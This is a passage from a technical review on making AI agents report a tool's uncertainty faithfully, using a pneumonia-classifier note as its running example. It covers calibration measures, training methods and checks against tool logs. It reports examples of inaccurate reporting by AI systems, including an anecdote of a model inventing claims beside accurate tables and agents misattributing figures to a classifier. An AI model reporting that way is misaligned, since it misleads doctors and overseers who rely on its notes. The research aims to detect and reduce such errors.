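| Agreement in outcome, judged by a model | three runs and three model calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

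These averages make every method look better than it would in practice, because they use its best variant for each model and set of tasks. A developer would have to choose the variant in advance, and a bad choice can perform much worse. For Qwen3.5 9B on telecom tasks, averaging the token-based score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the opening turn gave 0.23, far worse than guessing.

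Agreement between runs can be misleading because an agent that fails in the same way every time looks consistent. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, and judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.34 there, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Similarly, repeated runs that all rely on tool B would agree on the wrong probability of pneumonia.

Asking the model to assess its own run seems the best of the methods that need little compute, but it was also unreliable. On airline tasks, the AUROC for one version of the question ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 depending on the model. The uncertainty intervals are wide, so I wouldn't read much into small differences between methods.

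In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps per run, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also argue for checking calibration separately at several points in a run. Suppose an agent states a 60% chance of success at both an early and a late checkpoint. If 70 of 100 runs that reach the early checkpoint succeed, and 50 of 100 that reach the late one do, the pooled success rate is 60%. That matches the stated confidence, even though the agent is overconfident late in its runs, when it is about to write its conclusion. Lin and colleagues found this kind of late overconfidence in their data.

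### Calibrating from the whole run

A developer can also train a separate calibrator on past runs instead of relying on the agent's stated confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) do this in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration.

1. The software records the probability of every token the agent writes during a run.
2. It turns these into 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the start and end, and the number of steps.
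3. A logistic regression, trained on runs that a judge has marked as successes or failures, converts the features into a probability of success.

The calibrator is deliberately simple because labelled runs are expensive. With 100 to 400 examples, it was more accurate and much more stable than larger neural networks. The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the version of the calibrator that keeps only the most useful features.

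| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, calibrator | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The drop in error on HLE from 0.656 to 0.031 is less impressive than it looks, because a calibrator can get a tiny error on an agent that nearly always fails by giving every run a low probability. With an AUROC of 0.644, the calibrator separated the few successes from the failures only modestly better than the agent's stated confidence did.

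A calibrator trained on one kind of task may also fail on another. One trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.070, but its error on GPQA was 0.304. A calibrator trained on seven datasets together had a lower error on GAIA, a set of harder tasks that require planning and tools, than one trained on GAIA itself (0.118 compared with 0.142). However, the GAIA-trained calibrator ranked runs better.

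This approach can account for a tool's error on average. If an agent always writes "pneumonia" after tool B returns 0.72, and the developer trains the calibrator on the patients' true diagnoses, the calibrator can learn that such notes are right about 40% of the time. The token probabilities don't show which notes are right, and the calibrator will be wrong again if the hospital replaces tool B with tool A.

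### Good calibration with misreported scores

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still misreport every tool score. Suppose the well-calibrated tool A gives 100 patients a 0.90 probability of pneumonia and another 100 a probability of 0.50, and the agent writes "70% likely" for all 200. Of these patients, 90 + 50 = 140 have pneumonia, which is 70%, so the agent's calibration error is zero. But a doctor who reads the notes can't tell the patients at 90% from those at 50%.

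AUROC would detect that agent's fault, because its notes don't rank the patients at all. It would not detect the fault in an agent that corrects the classifier's scores properly but attributes the corrected figures to the classifier. In the clinic where pneumonia is rare, such an agent would turn 0.72 into 22% and write "The classifier gives 22%". Across many patients, its figures would match the true frequencies and rank the patients as well as the classifier does, even though every attribution would be false.

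Conversely, an agent that accurately writes "The classifier gives 72%" for every 0.72 from tool B will look badly overconfident if an auditor treats that figure as the agent's own estimate and so attributes the tool's miscalibration to the agent.

A single confidence level for a whole answer also doesn't show which statement in it is wrong. Sánchez describes one session in which Claude Fable 5 helped draft the audit paper. The model gave accurate tables from the result files alongside three invented claims about the study's design, with no obvious difference in tone. This is one anecdote, but a clinical note could fail in the same way, with a correct "72%" next to a made-up reason.

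If the agent states its own confidence in the note, it should say what it is confident about. "The classifier gives 72%, and I am 95% confident" could mean that the agent is sure it copied the number correctly, has the right scan, or has the right diagnosis. "The classifier gives 72%. I am 95% confident that the scan belongs to this patient" has only one meaning, and the hospital can check both statements.

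## Training trials for faithful hedging

A developer can prompt a model to hedge, as *MetaFaith* does, or train it to hedge without such a prompt. The training approach goes back to 2022, when Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to add a phrase such as "high confidence" to its answers. They used the model's measured accuracy as the target, so the training aimed at calibration rather than at matching the wording to the model's own uncertainty.

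Researchers have since trained models on disagreement among the models' own responses, on outcomes, and on exact Bayesian answers. No published trial seems to have trained a model to keep a tool's score in its prose, so these methods are only indirectly relevant to the pneumonia note.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own hedged answers

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* proposes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on examples the model itself produces. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples.

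1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. For each answer, the software works out what share of the other nine don't contradict it, and takes that as the model's confidence in the answer.
3. It looks up a matching hedge. Confidence above 0.55 gets "likely", above 0.70 "quite likely", above 0.80 "very likely" and above 0.90 "certain".
4. A second model works the hedge into the answer, or the software adds a sentence such as "It is quite likely" at the end.
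5. The developer fine-tunes the model on all ten hedged answers.

Nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong. Because the rare answers stay in the training data with weak hedges, the model should keep its mix of answers and change only how it words them.

The researchers trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 5,654 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. The table shows faithfulness scores on a measure by Yona and colleagues, where 1 means that the wording always matches the model's confidence.

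| Model | No request to hedge | Asked to express uncertainty | Trained, hedge worked in | Trained, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Training does seem to have put OLMo 2 13B's hedges in the right places. The trained model scored 0.78 while using strong hedges, calling 34% of its answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". By a rough calculation, a model that assigned hedges at random in those proportions would score only about 0.64. The 0.78 is less impressive on its own, since a model that used the same moderate hedge everywhere could score 0.75.

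The skill carried over to two other sets of factual questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The scale is crude at its ends, though. If a calibrated classifier returned 0.92 and the agent wrote "certain", it would be wrong for 8 patients in 100.

This method would probably do harm if used unchanged on the pneumonia note. If the agent reads 0.72 and writes "pneumonia" in all ten samples, its agreement is 1, and the software would add "It is certain." The developer would need to use the classifier's score in step 2 instead of the agreement. The rewriting step doesn't depend on where the confidence comes from. For example, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts a model to rewrite a given answer to match a list of target hedges, each with a range of perceived confidence.

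### Rewarding correct answers and accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so the model has no incentive to express doubt. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for inaccurate confidence and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

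The penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The absolute gap is not proper, because a model can improve its expected score by exaggerating. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected absolute gap of 0.42 if it states 0.7, but only 0.30 if it states 1.0.

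In RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives:

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time and states 0.7, its expected reward is 0.70 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.49. If it states 1.0, the expected reward drops to 0.70 − 0.3 × 1² = 0.40. The expected standard reward is 0.70 in both cases.

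A model that honestly states its chance *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so it also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this and note that some proper scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

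When confidence is zero, RLCR rewards a right answer no more than a wrong one. Xuan and colleagues removed this weakness from their reward for tool-using agents.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, from which the researchers had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions.

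| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Standard reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

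On unfamiliar questions, training with the standard reward made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. In a separate run on maths problems, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but a second model trained only to judge the answers did equally well and ranked them better.

The model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the gains don't come from that analysis. Without it, the RLCR model's error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, while the model trained with the standard reward still had an error of 0.34 when prompted to write the same analysis.

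The missing paragraphs make this trial somewhat like tool use, since the model has to judge how well the supplied text supports an answer. But the text contained no probabilities to report, and RLCR would be the wrong reward for training an agent to report one. If an agent trained with the miscalibrated tool B, 40 of every 100 patients the tool scored at 0.72 would have pneumonia. For these patients, answering "pneumonia" with 0.72 confidence has an expected reward of 0.06. Lowering the confidence to 0.40 raises that to 0.16, and the best option is to answer "no pneumonia" with 0.60 confidence, for 0.36. The agent would learn to overrule the tool. That is right when the agent gives its own estimate, but the reward gives it no reason to report accurately that the classifier returned 72%.

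### Several answers, and targets between 0 and 1

A model that gives one answer with one confidence can't report a second possible diagnosis. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) therefore trained Qwen3 8B to give several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its correctness (1 if correct, 0 if not). In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30.

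On DDXPlus, a dataset of invented patients who each have several plausible diagnoses, the trained model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses in a set of three, compared with 0.65 from three separate runs of a model trained with single-answer RLCR. It also used about a third as many tokens, but its top diagnosis was right less often (43% compared with 55%).

This format would suit a classifier that returns 95% for effusion and 86% for atelectasis, because the second finding would have its own place in the reply. The reward still compares the confidences with the accepted diagnoses, not with any tool's scores.

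*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the right-or-wrong target with a graded one. Whether a single answer is right or wrong gives the model little information about how unsure it should have been.

1. The software samples several answers to a question and measures how widely their meanings spread, using a form of entropy.
2. It fits a curve on separate questions with known answers, which turns the spread into a probability of error.
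3. The model reads the question and an answer it gave earlier, reasons about its uncertainty and states its own probability of error.
4. It receives 1 minus the gap between the two probabilities. Any gap below 0.05 counts as 0.05, so the model gains nothing from greater precision.

The plain gap is safe here because the target is a probability and not a yes or no.

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Calibration error, factual questions | AUROC | Calibration error, school maths | AUROC |
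|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Graded target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The models trained only on factual questions, so the maths results test transfer. On maths, models trained with the two rewards ranked answers about equally well, but only those trained with the graded target gave usable probabilities. The comparison covers one model, and its Brier reward scored only the confidence, unlike full RLCR.

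This reward is the easiest of those described so far to adapt to the pneumonia note, because it already compares a number the model writes with a number that existed beforehand. A developer could use the classifier's 0.72 as the target.

### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

A model could also learn to handle uncertainty by imitating a program that applies Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. It has to infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

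The researchers fine-tuned three models on conversations with one of two teachers. One teacher had the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The other, a Bayesian program, had only the information an assistant could have, so it was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds, when the Bayesian program reached 81%.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Always-right teacher | Bayesian teacher |
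|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The teacher that made mistakes worked better, plausibly because its recommendations follow from the evidence in the conversation, while a right answer in the first round depends partly on information the model could not have inferred. The same could apply to notes. If a developer trains an agent on the patients' true diagnoses, the agent sees "pneumonia" after some scores of 0.72 and "clear" after others, with nothing in the input to explain the difference. Training on notes that say "72%" would give it a target it can predict from the input. This is an inference from flight recommendations to medical scans, and nobody seems to have tested it.

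The models kept much of the skill on new tasks. In hotel recommendations, Gemma reached 66% accuracy after Bayesian teaching, compared with 53% after the always-right teacher and 37% without fine-tuning. In a shopping task with real products, the corresponding figures were 73%, 61% and 54%. Accuracy was lower with human users, whose choices didn't always fit their stated preferences.

Copying a Bayesian program's choices doesn't fully teach a model how sure to be. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the trained Gemma model chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained with the always-right teacher. But it put more probability on its chosen flight than the program did, probably because the training conversations contained the program's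 recommendation but not how close the runner-up was. An agent trained on one-line diagnoses from a perfect Bayesian doctor could become overconfident in the same way.

### Training on a source's stated record

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* comes closest to training a model to use a tool's reliability. Each prompt asks a yes-or-no question and gives the starting odds, a set of reports, and each source's record of right and wrong measurements. The prompt also states whether each report contains a new observation or repeats an earlier one.

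The training target is the exact posterior. A report from a source with *c* right and *w* wrong measurements multiplies the odds by (*c* + 1)/(*w* + 1). Starting from even odds, a report from a source that was right 8 times out of 10 raises the probability to 75%, and one from a source that was right 80 times out of 100 raises it to 79%. The second probability is higher because the longer record is better evidence of the same 80% accuracy.

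The trial compared two ways of training Qwen3 4B and Phi-4 mini. The first rewarded answers close to the exact posterior. The second also penalised the model if repeating or reordering reports changed its answer, or if earlier repetition changed the effect of a new observation.

Repeating old evidence eight times moved Qwen's answer by an average of 1.01 log-odds after the simpler training, enough to turn 50% into 73%, and by 0.09 after the fuller training, enough to turn 50% into 52%. After the fuller training, the model still responded to new evidence. When two reports had the same author and result and differed only in whether the observation was new, its answers showed 78% of the correct difference, compared with 3% after the simpler training.

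The new-evidence errors were smaller but still substantial, at 0.40 log-odds compared with 0.68. Transfer was weakest for unfamiliar numbers. When the test used starting odds and records that hadn't appeared in training, the fuller method's probabilities were further from the exact posterior overall than the simpler method's. This matters for agents because every new tool has a new record.

These models learned to use a stated reliability, but they never wrote a conclusion. The researchers measured each probability by how strongly the model favoured "YES" over "NO" as its next word. A model could give "YES" a probability of exactly 75% and still write "yes" without a hedge. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning does train the wording, but it uses no number from outside the model.

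### What a reward for passing on a score would compare

Existing rewards for tool use don't measure how faithfully an agent reports uncertainty. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for being confident when its decision about calling a tool is correct. That may not help with the conclusion because, as Lin and colleagues note, an agent can be overconfident in its decision to call a tool and underconfident in its final answer, or the reverse. Yang and colleagues tried training against false tool returns, which rewards resistance to bad results rather than accurate reporting.

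The following design is an inference from these trials. A reward for carrying uncertainty into the note would have to compare the note with the tool's output. If the note gives a number, software could check the tool's name, the condition, the probability and the interval against the classifier's output. If it uses words, a second model could read only the conclusion and estimate the probability of pneumonia a doctor would infer from it. The reward would fall as that estimate moved away from 0.72.

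The size of the penalty matters because a small bonus for fluent writing could outweigh a small penalty. Suppose the target is 72% and a reader takes "The scan shows pneumonia" to mean 98%. The squared gap is only 0.07, while the absolute gap is 0.26. Because the target is a known number, penalizing the absolute gap wouldn't encourage exaggeration.

The developer should also vary the classifier's score while leaving the rest of the case unchanged. Otherwise the agent could learn to write "likely" in every note, or to guess the score from the patient's symptoms. Grading the conclusion on its own would stop the agent from writing "The scan shows pneumonia" and pasting the figures at the bottom of the note.

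The agent's own estimate needs a separate reward, computed from the patients' diagnoses with a proper scoring rule. With tool B, an agent should earn full marks for "The classifier gives 72%, but its record suggests about 40%." A single reward for both figures would push one of them towards the wrong target.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a similar reward without a tool. Qwen3 8B read tables, weather descriptions or clinical notes and stated a probability. Its reward was 1 minus the squared difference between that probability and the exact posterior. Its stated probabilities improved in all three settings, but its decisions, such as whether to send a patient for further tests, improved much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Training on decisions alone improved the decisions but changed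 the stated probabilities little.

Rewarding an agent for copying "72%" may not improve the recommendation that follows. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability directly and asked only for the action with the lower expected cost. It chose correctly 87% to 90% of the time with reasoning off, and reliably with a medium amount of reasoning. Keeping the probability visible helped the trained Qwen model too, which is a reason to have the agent write down the tool's score before making a recommendation.

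### Preference training and confident prose

Training for faithful hedging may have to work against another part of a model's training. Developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose confident answers, the language model learns to sound confident.

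*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found signs, in both language models and a reward model, that preference training discourages hedging. Versions of GPT-3 without preference training used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version with it did the opposite. When a public reward model scored the openings of answers about capital cities, plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86.

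The human preferences used to train such reward models were less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. People seem to have preferred plain statements and mildly disliked hedges. But in a trivia game with 25 participants, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openly confident ones. Preference training may therefore most favour plain statements such as "The scan shows pneumonia", which a doctor would probably read as certain.

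Later work finds the same bias in other reward models. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), every reward model tested preferred answers with high stated confidence. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that models sometimes write longer answers when unsure because they hedge. A developer who penalises length could therefore remove hedges by accident.

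This evidence shows a real pressure, but preference training remains only a possible cause of the certainty distortion that Belem and colleagues measured.

The bias also seems correctable. *One Bias After Another* describes a method that reduced it in every reward model tested. The corrected models still preferred a direct answer to a hedged one when they could already rank the answers correctly. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning changed the wording of models that had already learned to follow instructions, with about 15 hours of data preparation and 2.5 hours of fine-tuning on one graphics processor. A developer who runs preference training after such fine-tuning should check that the hedges remain.

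Reporting a tool's score may also avoid much of the penalty for hedging. The tests used phrases such as "I think it's", which make the speaker sound unsure, while "The classifier gives a 72% probability of pneumonia" states an uncertain result directly. Reward models may still treat that sentence as a hedge, which a developer could test by scoring the same note with and without the figure.

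## Checking a report against its tool outputs

Even an agent trained to hedge will sometimes write "The scan shows pneumonia" when the classifier returned 0.72. A developer can catch some of these errors before a doctor reads them by using software to compare the text with the recorded tool output, which is easier than checking whether the patient has pneumonia.

### A check on the pneumonia note

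Suppose the archive search returns a scan with a 0.9 probability of belonging to this patient, the classifier returns 0.72 for it, and the agent drafts this note:

"The scan shows pneumonia. The image classifier gives a 72% probability (95% interval 60% to 82%) and is 90% reliable."

A check could work as follows.

1. While the tools run, software logs every tool score with its meaning and source. It also logs any number that code calculates from those scores.
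2. A language model lists the claims in the note. For each claim, it records the quantity, the number (if there is one) and whether the claim is for or against pneumonia. The model shouldn't see the log, or it may record what the note ought to have claimed.
3. The software matches each claim to a log entry by meaning and source, not by digits. It then goes through the log in the other direction to find scores that the note omits.
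4. Code compares the numbers and the direction. A second model estimates the probability a reader would infer from the wording, and code compares that with the score too.
5. The software sends each mismatch back to the agent with the correct value, then checks the revised note.

The log for this case has four entries.

| Value | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | Probability of pneumonia, given this scan | Image classifier |
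| 0.60 to 0.82 | 95% interval for that probability | Image classifier |
| 0.90 | Probability that the scan is this patient's | Archive search |
| 0.66 | Probability of pneumonia, allowing for a wrong scan | Code: 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.10 |

The check finds two false claims and an omission.

| Claim in the draft | Result |
|---|---|
| "The scan shows pneumonia" | Right direction, but a reader would infer about 98%, not 72% |
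| "72% probability" | Match |
| "95% interval 60% to 82%" | Match |
| "90% reliable" | The 0.90 describes the archive search, not the classifier |
| No claim | The note omits the doubt about whose scan it is, and the 0.66 |

The agent could then write, "Pneumonia is likely but not confirmed (about 66%). The image classifier gives a 72% probability (95% interval 60% to 82%), and the scan is 90% likely to be this patient's."

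Step 4 needs to allow only for rounding when it checks numbers, but it needs a much wider margin for words, perhaps 15 percentage points, because people's readings of "likely" differ by about that much.

### Extracting values and comparing them with the source

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tested a similar loop on written explanations of a classifier's predictions, such as whether a student will pass an exam. The writing model receives a table of the features that most influenced the prediction. A checking model reads the finished explanation and extracts each feature's rank, direction of influence and value into a dictionary. Ordinary code compares the dictionary with the table, and the writing model revises the explanation if they don't match.

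The experiment started with 100 explanations, the weakest of four batches by an older DeepSeek model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both checked and revised them. The number containing an error fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Most of the errors concerned the order of importance. The values were 99% correct before any revision, which fits Van den Bulck and colleagues' earlier finding that models copy numbers well but often misstate the reasons behind them.

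In the simplest design, the checker named only the type of error, such as a wrong value for the "savings" feature. With this feedback, a newer DeepSeek model still had 14 faulty explanations after two revisions, compared with 5 when the feedback also gave the correction. Claude did better with the vaguer feedback, partly because the detailed instructions sometimes limited it to reordering sentences. A checker should therefore supply the correct value but leave the agent free to reword the sentence.

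The fall from 30 errors to 3 is encouraging, but the same checker guided the revisions and counted the errors. It also accepted vague values, such as "many" in place of 5, so a writer could pass by deleting a wrong number. He and Martens did not search the approved explanations for missed errors, though they cite an earlier validation of the method that found none. Some of the remaining errors were the checker's misreadings, so the true count may have been lower.

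The rule on vague values would not work in the pneumonia case, because a note that replaced "72%" with "some signs of pneumonia" would pass. The dictionary also covers only the features, not the predicted probability or how sure the text sounds.

Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, come closer to checking a tool score. One of their agent's tools returns a calibrated probability that an insurer will refuse a claim, a risk level, and a plain-language statement of the tool's reliability. To evaluate the report, software compares every number in it with the tool outputs and the retrieved policy documents, allowing for rounding. On synthetic insurance claims, the software traced 98% of the numbers to these sources.

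That is a high rate per number, but if each number independently had a 2% chance of being untraceable, a report with 20 numbers would contain at least one untraceable number about a third of the time. Not all of these would be mistakes, because the check also counts values the model derived as unsupported if the evidence doesn't state them. The 66% in the revised pneumonia note would fail for this reason if code hadn't added it to the log.

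Checking only that the numbers match isn't enough. The draft pneumonia note would pass that check, because every number in it, including the 90%, appears in the log.

### Report schemas

A developer can also require the report to include a section on uncertainty. *AutoHealth* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that build prediction models from health data and then write a report with three fixed sections, on the data, the model's performance and its uncertainty. The reporting agent must also explain when a user can trust the predictions and when a person should review them.

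The main experiment measured the prediction models and did not measure the reports. The system completed all 17 tasks, meaning that it trained a model for each one and estimated that model's uncertainty. Its average uncertainty score was 50.2% higher than that of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The only evidence on the reports is one case study, which predicted respiratory disease from symptoms and cough recordings. The report showed that the model's wrong predictions tended to be its more uncertain ones. When the system set aside the most uncertain 20% of cases, its macro-F1 (a score that gives each class equal weight) on the rest rose from 0.838 to 0.928. This finding is useful for deciding which patients a doctor should review. But one good report can't show how often the text agrees with the results, and Xia and colleagues give no error rate for the reports.

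For the pneumonia note, a schema could require separate fields for the classifier's score, its interval, the tool's record and the agent's own estimate. Software can easily reject a note with an empty field, but it can't determine from the layout whether a field is correct or whether the headline above it still reads "The scan shows pneumonia". Another model can also easily drop a separate uncertainty section when it summarises the report.

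### Confidence tags on individual claims

Attaching the uncertainty to each claim makes the two harder to separate. In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) built a research agent that splits a topic into smaller questions, searches the web for answers and writes a report with tags such as "CONFIDENCE:8" after individual claims. A trained part of the model produces each confidence score from the model's reasoning and the evidence it has read so far.

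Yuan and colleagues measured calibration on difficult search questions, where the agent's normalised calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. They also scored whole reports for quality, and the agent ranked below the dedicated research agents in the comparison but above several models with search. Neither test checked whether claims tagged 8 in a report are right more often than claims tagged 3. The abstract says the method increases user trust, but the experiments did not measure trust.

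The paper's example suggests that the tags need checking. The paper describes a score above 6 as high confidence and one below 4 as low. It gives Warren Buffett's preference for companies with lasting advantages, such as Coca-Cola, as a high-confidence case, but in the sample report, the sentence on lasting advantages has a 5 and the one on Coca-Cola has a 3.

In another part of the example, the agent's confidence rose from 3 to 8 after it opened a web page. As printed in the paper, the page contained only a sentence that had already appeared in the search results. The agent seems to have counted the same evidence twice, though this is a single case.

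A tag like this also expresses the agent's confidence rather than a tool's. If the agent wrote "pneumonia (CONFIDENCE:8)", a doctor couldn't tell whether the 8 came from the classifier or from the agent's own reading. The doctor also shouldn't read the 8 as 80%. Yuan and colleagues say their signal reflects how well the evidence supports a conclusion and doesn't directly estimate the probability that the answer is right. A tag that links the claim to a log entry would be more useful, because software could check it.

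### The perturbation test

A developer can test whether a note's wording depends on the score by changing only the score. Checking a single note can't show this, because an agent that writes "likely" in every note will pass whenever the classifier returns 0.72. The version of the test below is a proposal assembled from existing methods, not taken from a published study.

1. The developer picks a case in which both a middling and a high score would be believable, and fixes the patient's history, the prompt and the other tool returns.
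2. The software replaces the classifier's output with 0.55 and a suitable interval, then runs the agent 20 times. It does the same with 0.95.
3. A judge model reads only the conclusion of each note and estimates the probability of pneumonia that a reader would infer.
4. The developer compares the change in the average estimate with the change in the score.

Scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both favour pneumonia, so the agent can keep the same diagnosis and should change only how sure it sounds. Suppose the judge's average estimate of the confidence expressed in the notes is 80% for those written at 0.55 and 84% for those written at 0.95. The expressed confidence has then risen by only 4 points for a 40-point rise in the score.

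How much the probability in the note should change depends on whether it is the classifier's score or the agent's own estimate. If the score changes from 0.55 to 0.95, a note that reports the score should change by 40 percentage points. The agent's own estimate should change by more in the clinic where pneumonia is rare. After the earlier correction for that rarity, the two scores become 12% and 68%, a difference of 56 points.

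The test needs controls. The 20 runs at each score show how much the notes vary by chance. Changing something irrelevant, such as the scan's file name, should have no effect. The developer should also try several scores between 0.55 and 0.95, since an agent that wrote "possible" below 0.90 and "certain" above it could look fine if only those two were tested. If the conclusion contains a figure, the judge will read it, so repeating the judging with the figures hidden would test the wording alone.

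*DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial precedent from chemistry. It presents a tool that predicts how well a substance dissolves and uses a language model to explain each prediction. To test whether the explanations depended on the tool, the researchers ran the same prompts with the trained predictor and with a randomly initialised copy. A judge model rated the agreement between the two sets of explanations at 1.83 out of 5 on average, over 30 samples. If the language model had been drawing only on general chemistry, the agreement should have been much higher.

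But swapping the predictor changes its reasons as well as its result. Low agreement doesn't show whether the explanations became more or less certain, because a model could change every reason and keep the same confident tone. The closest warning for agents comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that the reliability labels they tested made little difference to how often models adopted false search results. They didn't measure wording, but their experiment suggests that some agents would barely react to the score.

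### Templates, inserted numbers and checked prose

A developer can have code supply the numbers instead of finding the model's errors afterwards. With a template, code writes the whole sentence, such as "The image classifier gives a [score]% probability of pneumonia", and fills the gap from the log. With code-inserted numbers, the language model writes the prose with a field name in place of each number, and code replaces the field name with the value.

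| Method | Main strength | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Fixes both the number and the words around it | A badly worded template spoils every note, and unusual cases may not fit |
| Code-inserted numbers | The digits always match the log | The model can choose the wrong field or write a misleading sentence around it |
| Free prose with a check | Can combine and explain any mix of evidence | The checker can misread the text or miss an omission |

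If code inserts the numbers before a language model writes the final text, the model can still get the facts wrong. In *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026), a system that explains predicted deaths among intensive-care patients with heart failure, code writes the passages that list the main risk factors and the patient's values. A language model then combines these passages with clinical notes and background knowledge into an interpretation. In some runs, a small model wrote that a patient was receiving two heart drugs when the data showed that the patient wasn't. A larger model was more reliable, but the paper reports that the system still sometimes added outside information despite explicit rules.

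If code fills in the numbers after the model has finished, the model can't miscopy them, and the software can reject any number the model typed itself. The model still needs the score as input to choose words that fit it. Once the code has filled the fields, "72%" is ordinary text that the next model can drop or change, so the hospital should store the original score alongside the note.

None of these studies compares the three methods directly. For a short clinical note, the safest combination is probably a template for the classifier's result, free prose for the agent's interpretation and a check on the whole note. A template suits the result because that sentence is nearly the same for every patient, but the interpretation has to cover symptoms and history that no template could fully anticipate.

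### Correct digits under a misleading headline

The most important mismatch in the draft note is between its opening sentence and its figures. A template can't prevent this if the model writes the opening sentence, and it may make the problem worse by adding an exact figure that makes the sentence seem more credible. The software should therefore check the opening sentence on its own, as if the reader would see nothing else.

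Checking a report would be simpler if its headline had to contain the score, because code can compare "72%" with the log without interpreting a hedge. A similar benefit appeared by accident in work by He and Martens. In one explanation, the writer used "slightly", "minor" and "likely" to describe the effects of three features, and the checker couldn't tell which mattered most. In another version, the writer called them the second, third and fourth most important, and the checker read them correctly.

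### When the judge misreads a hedge

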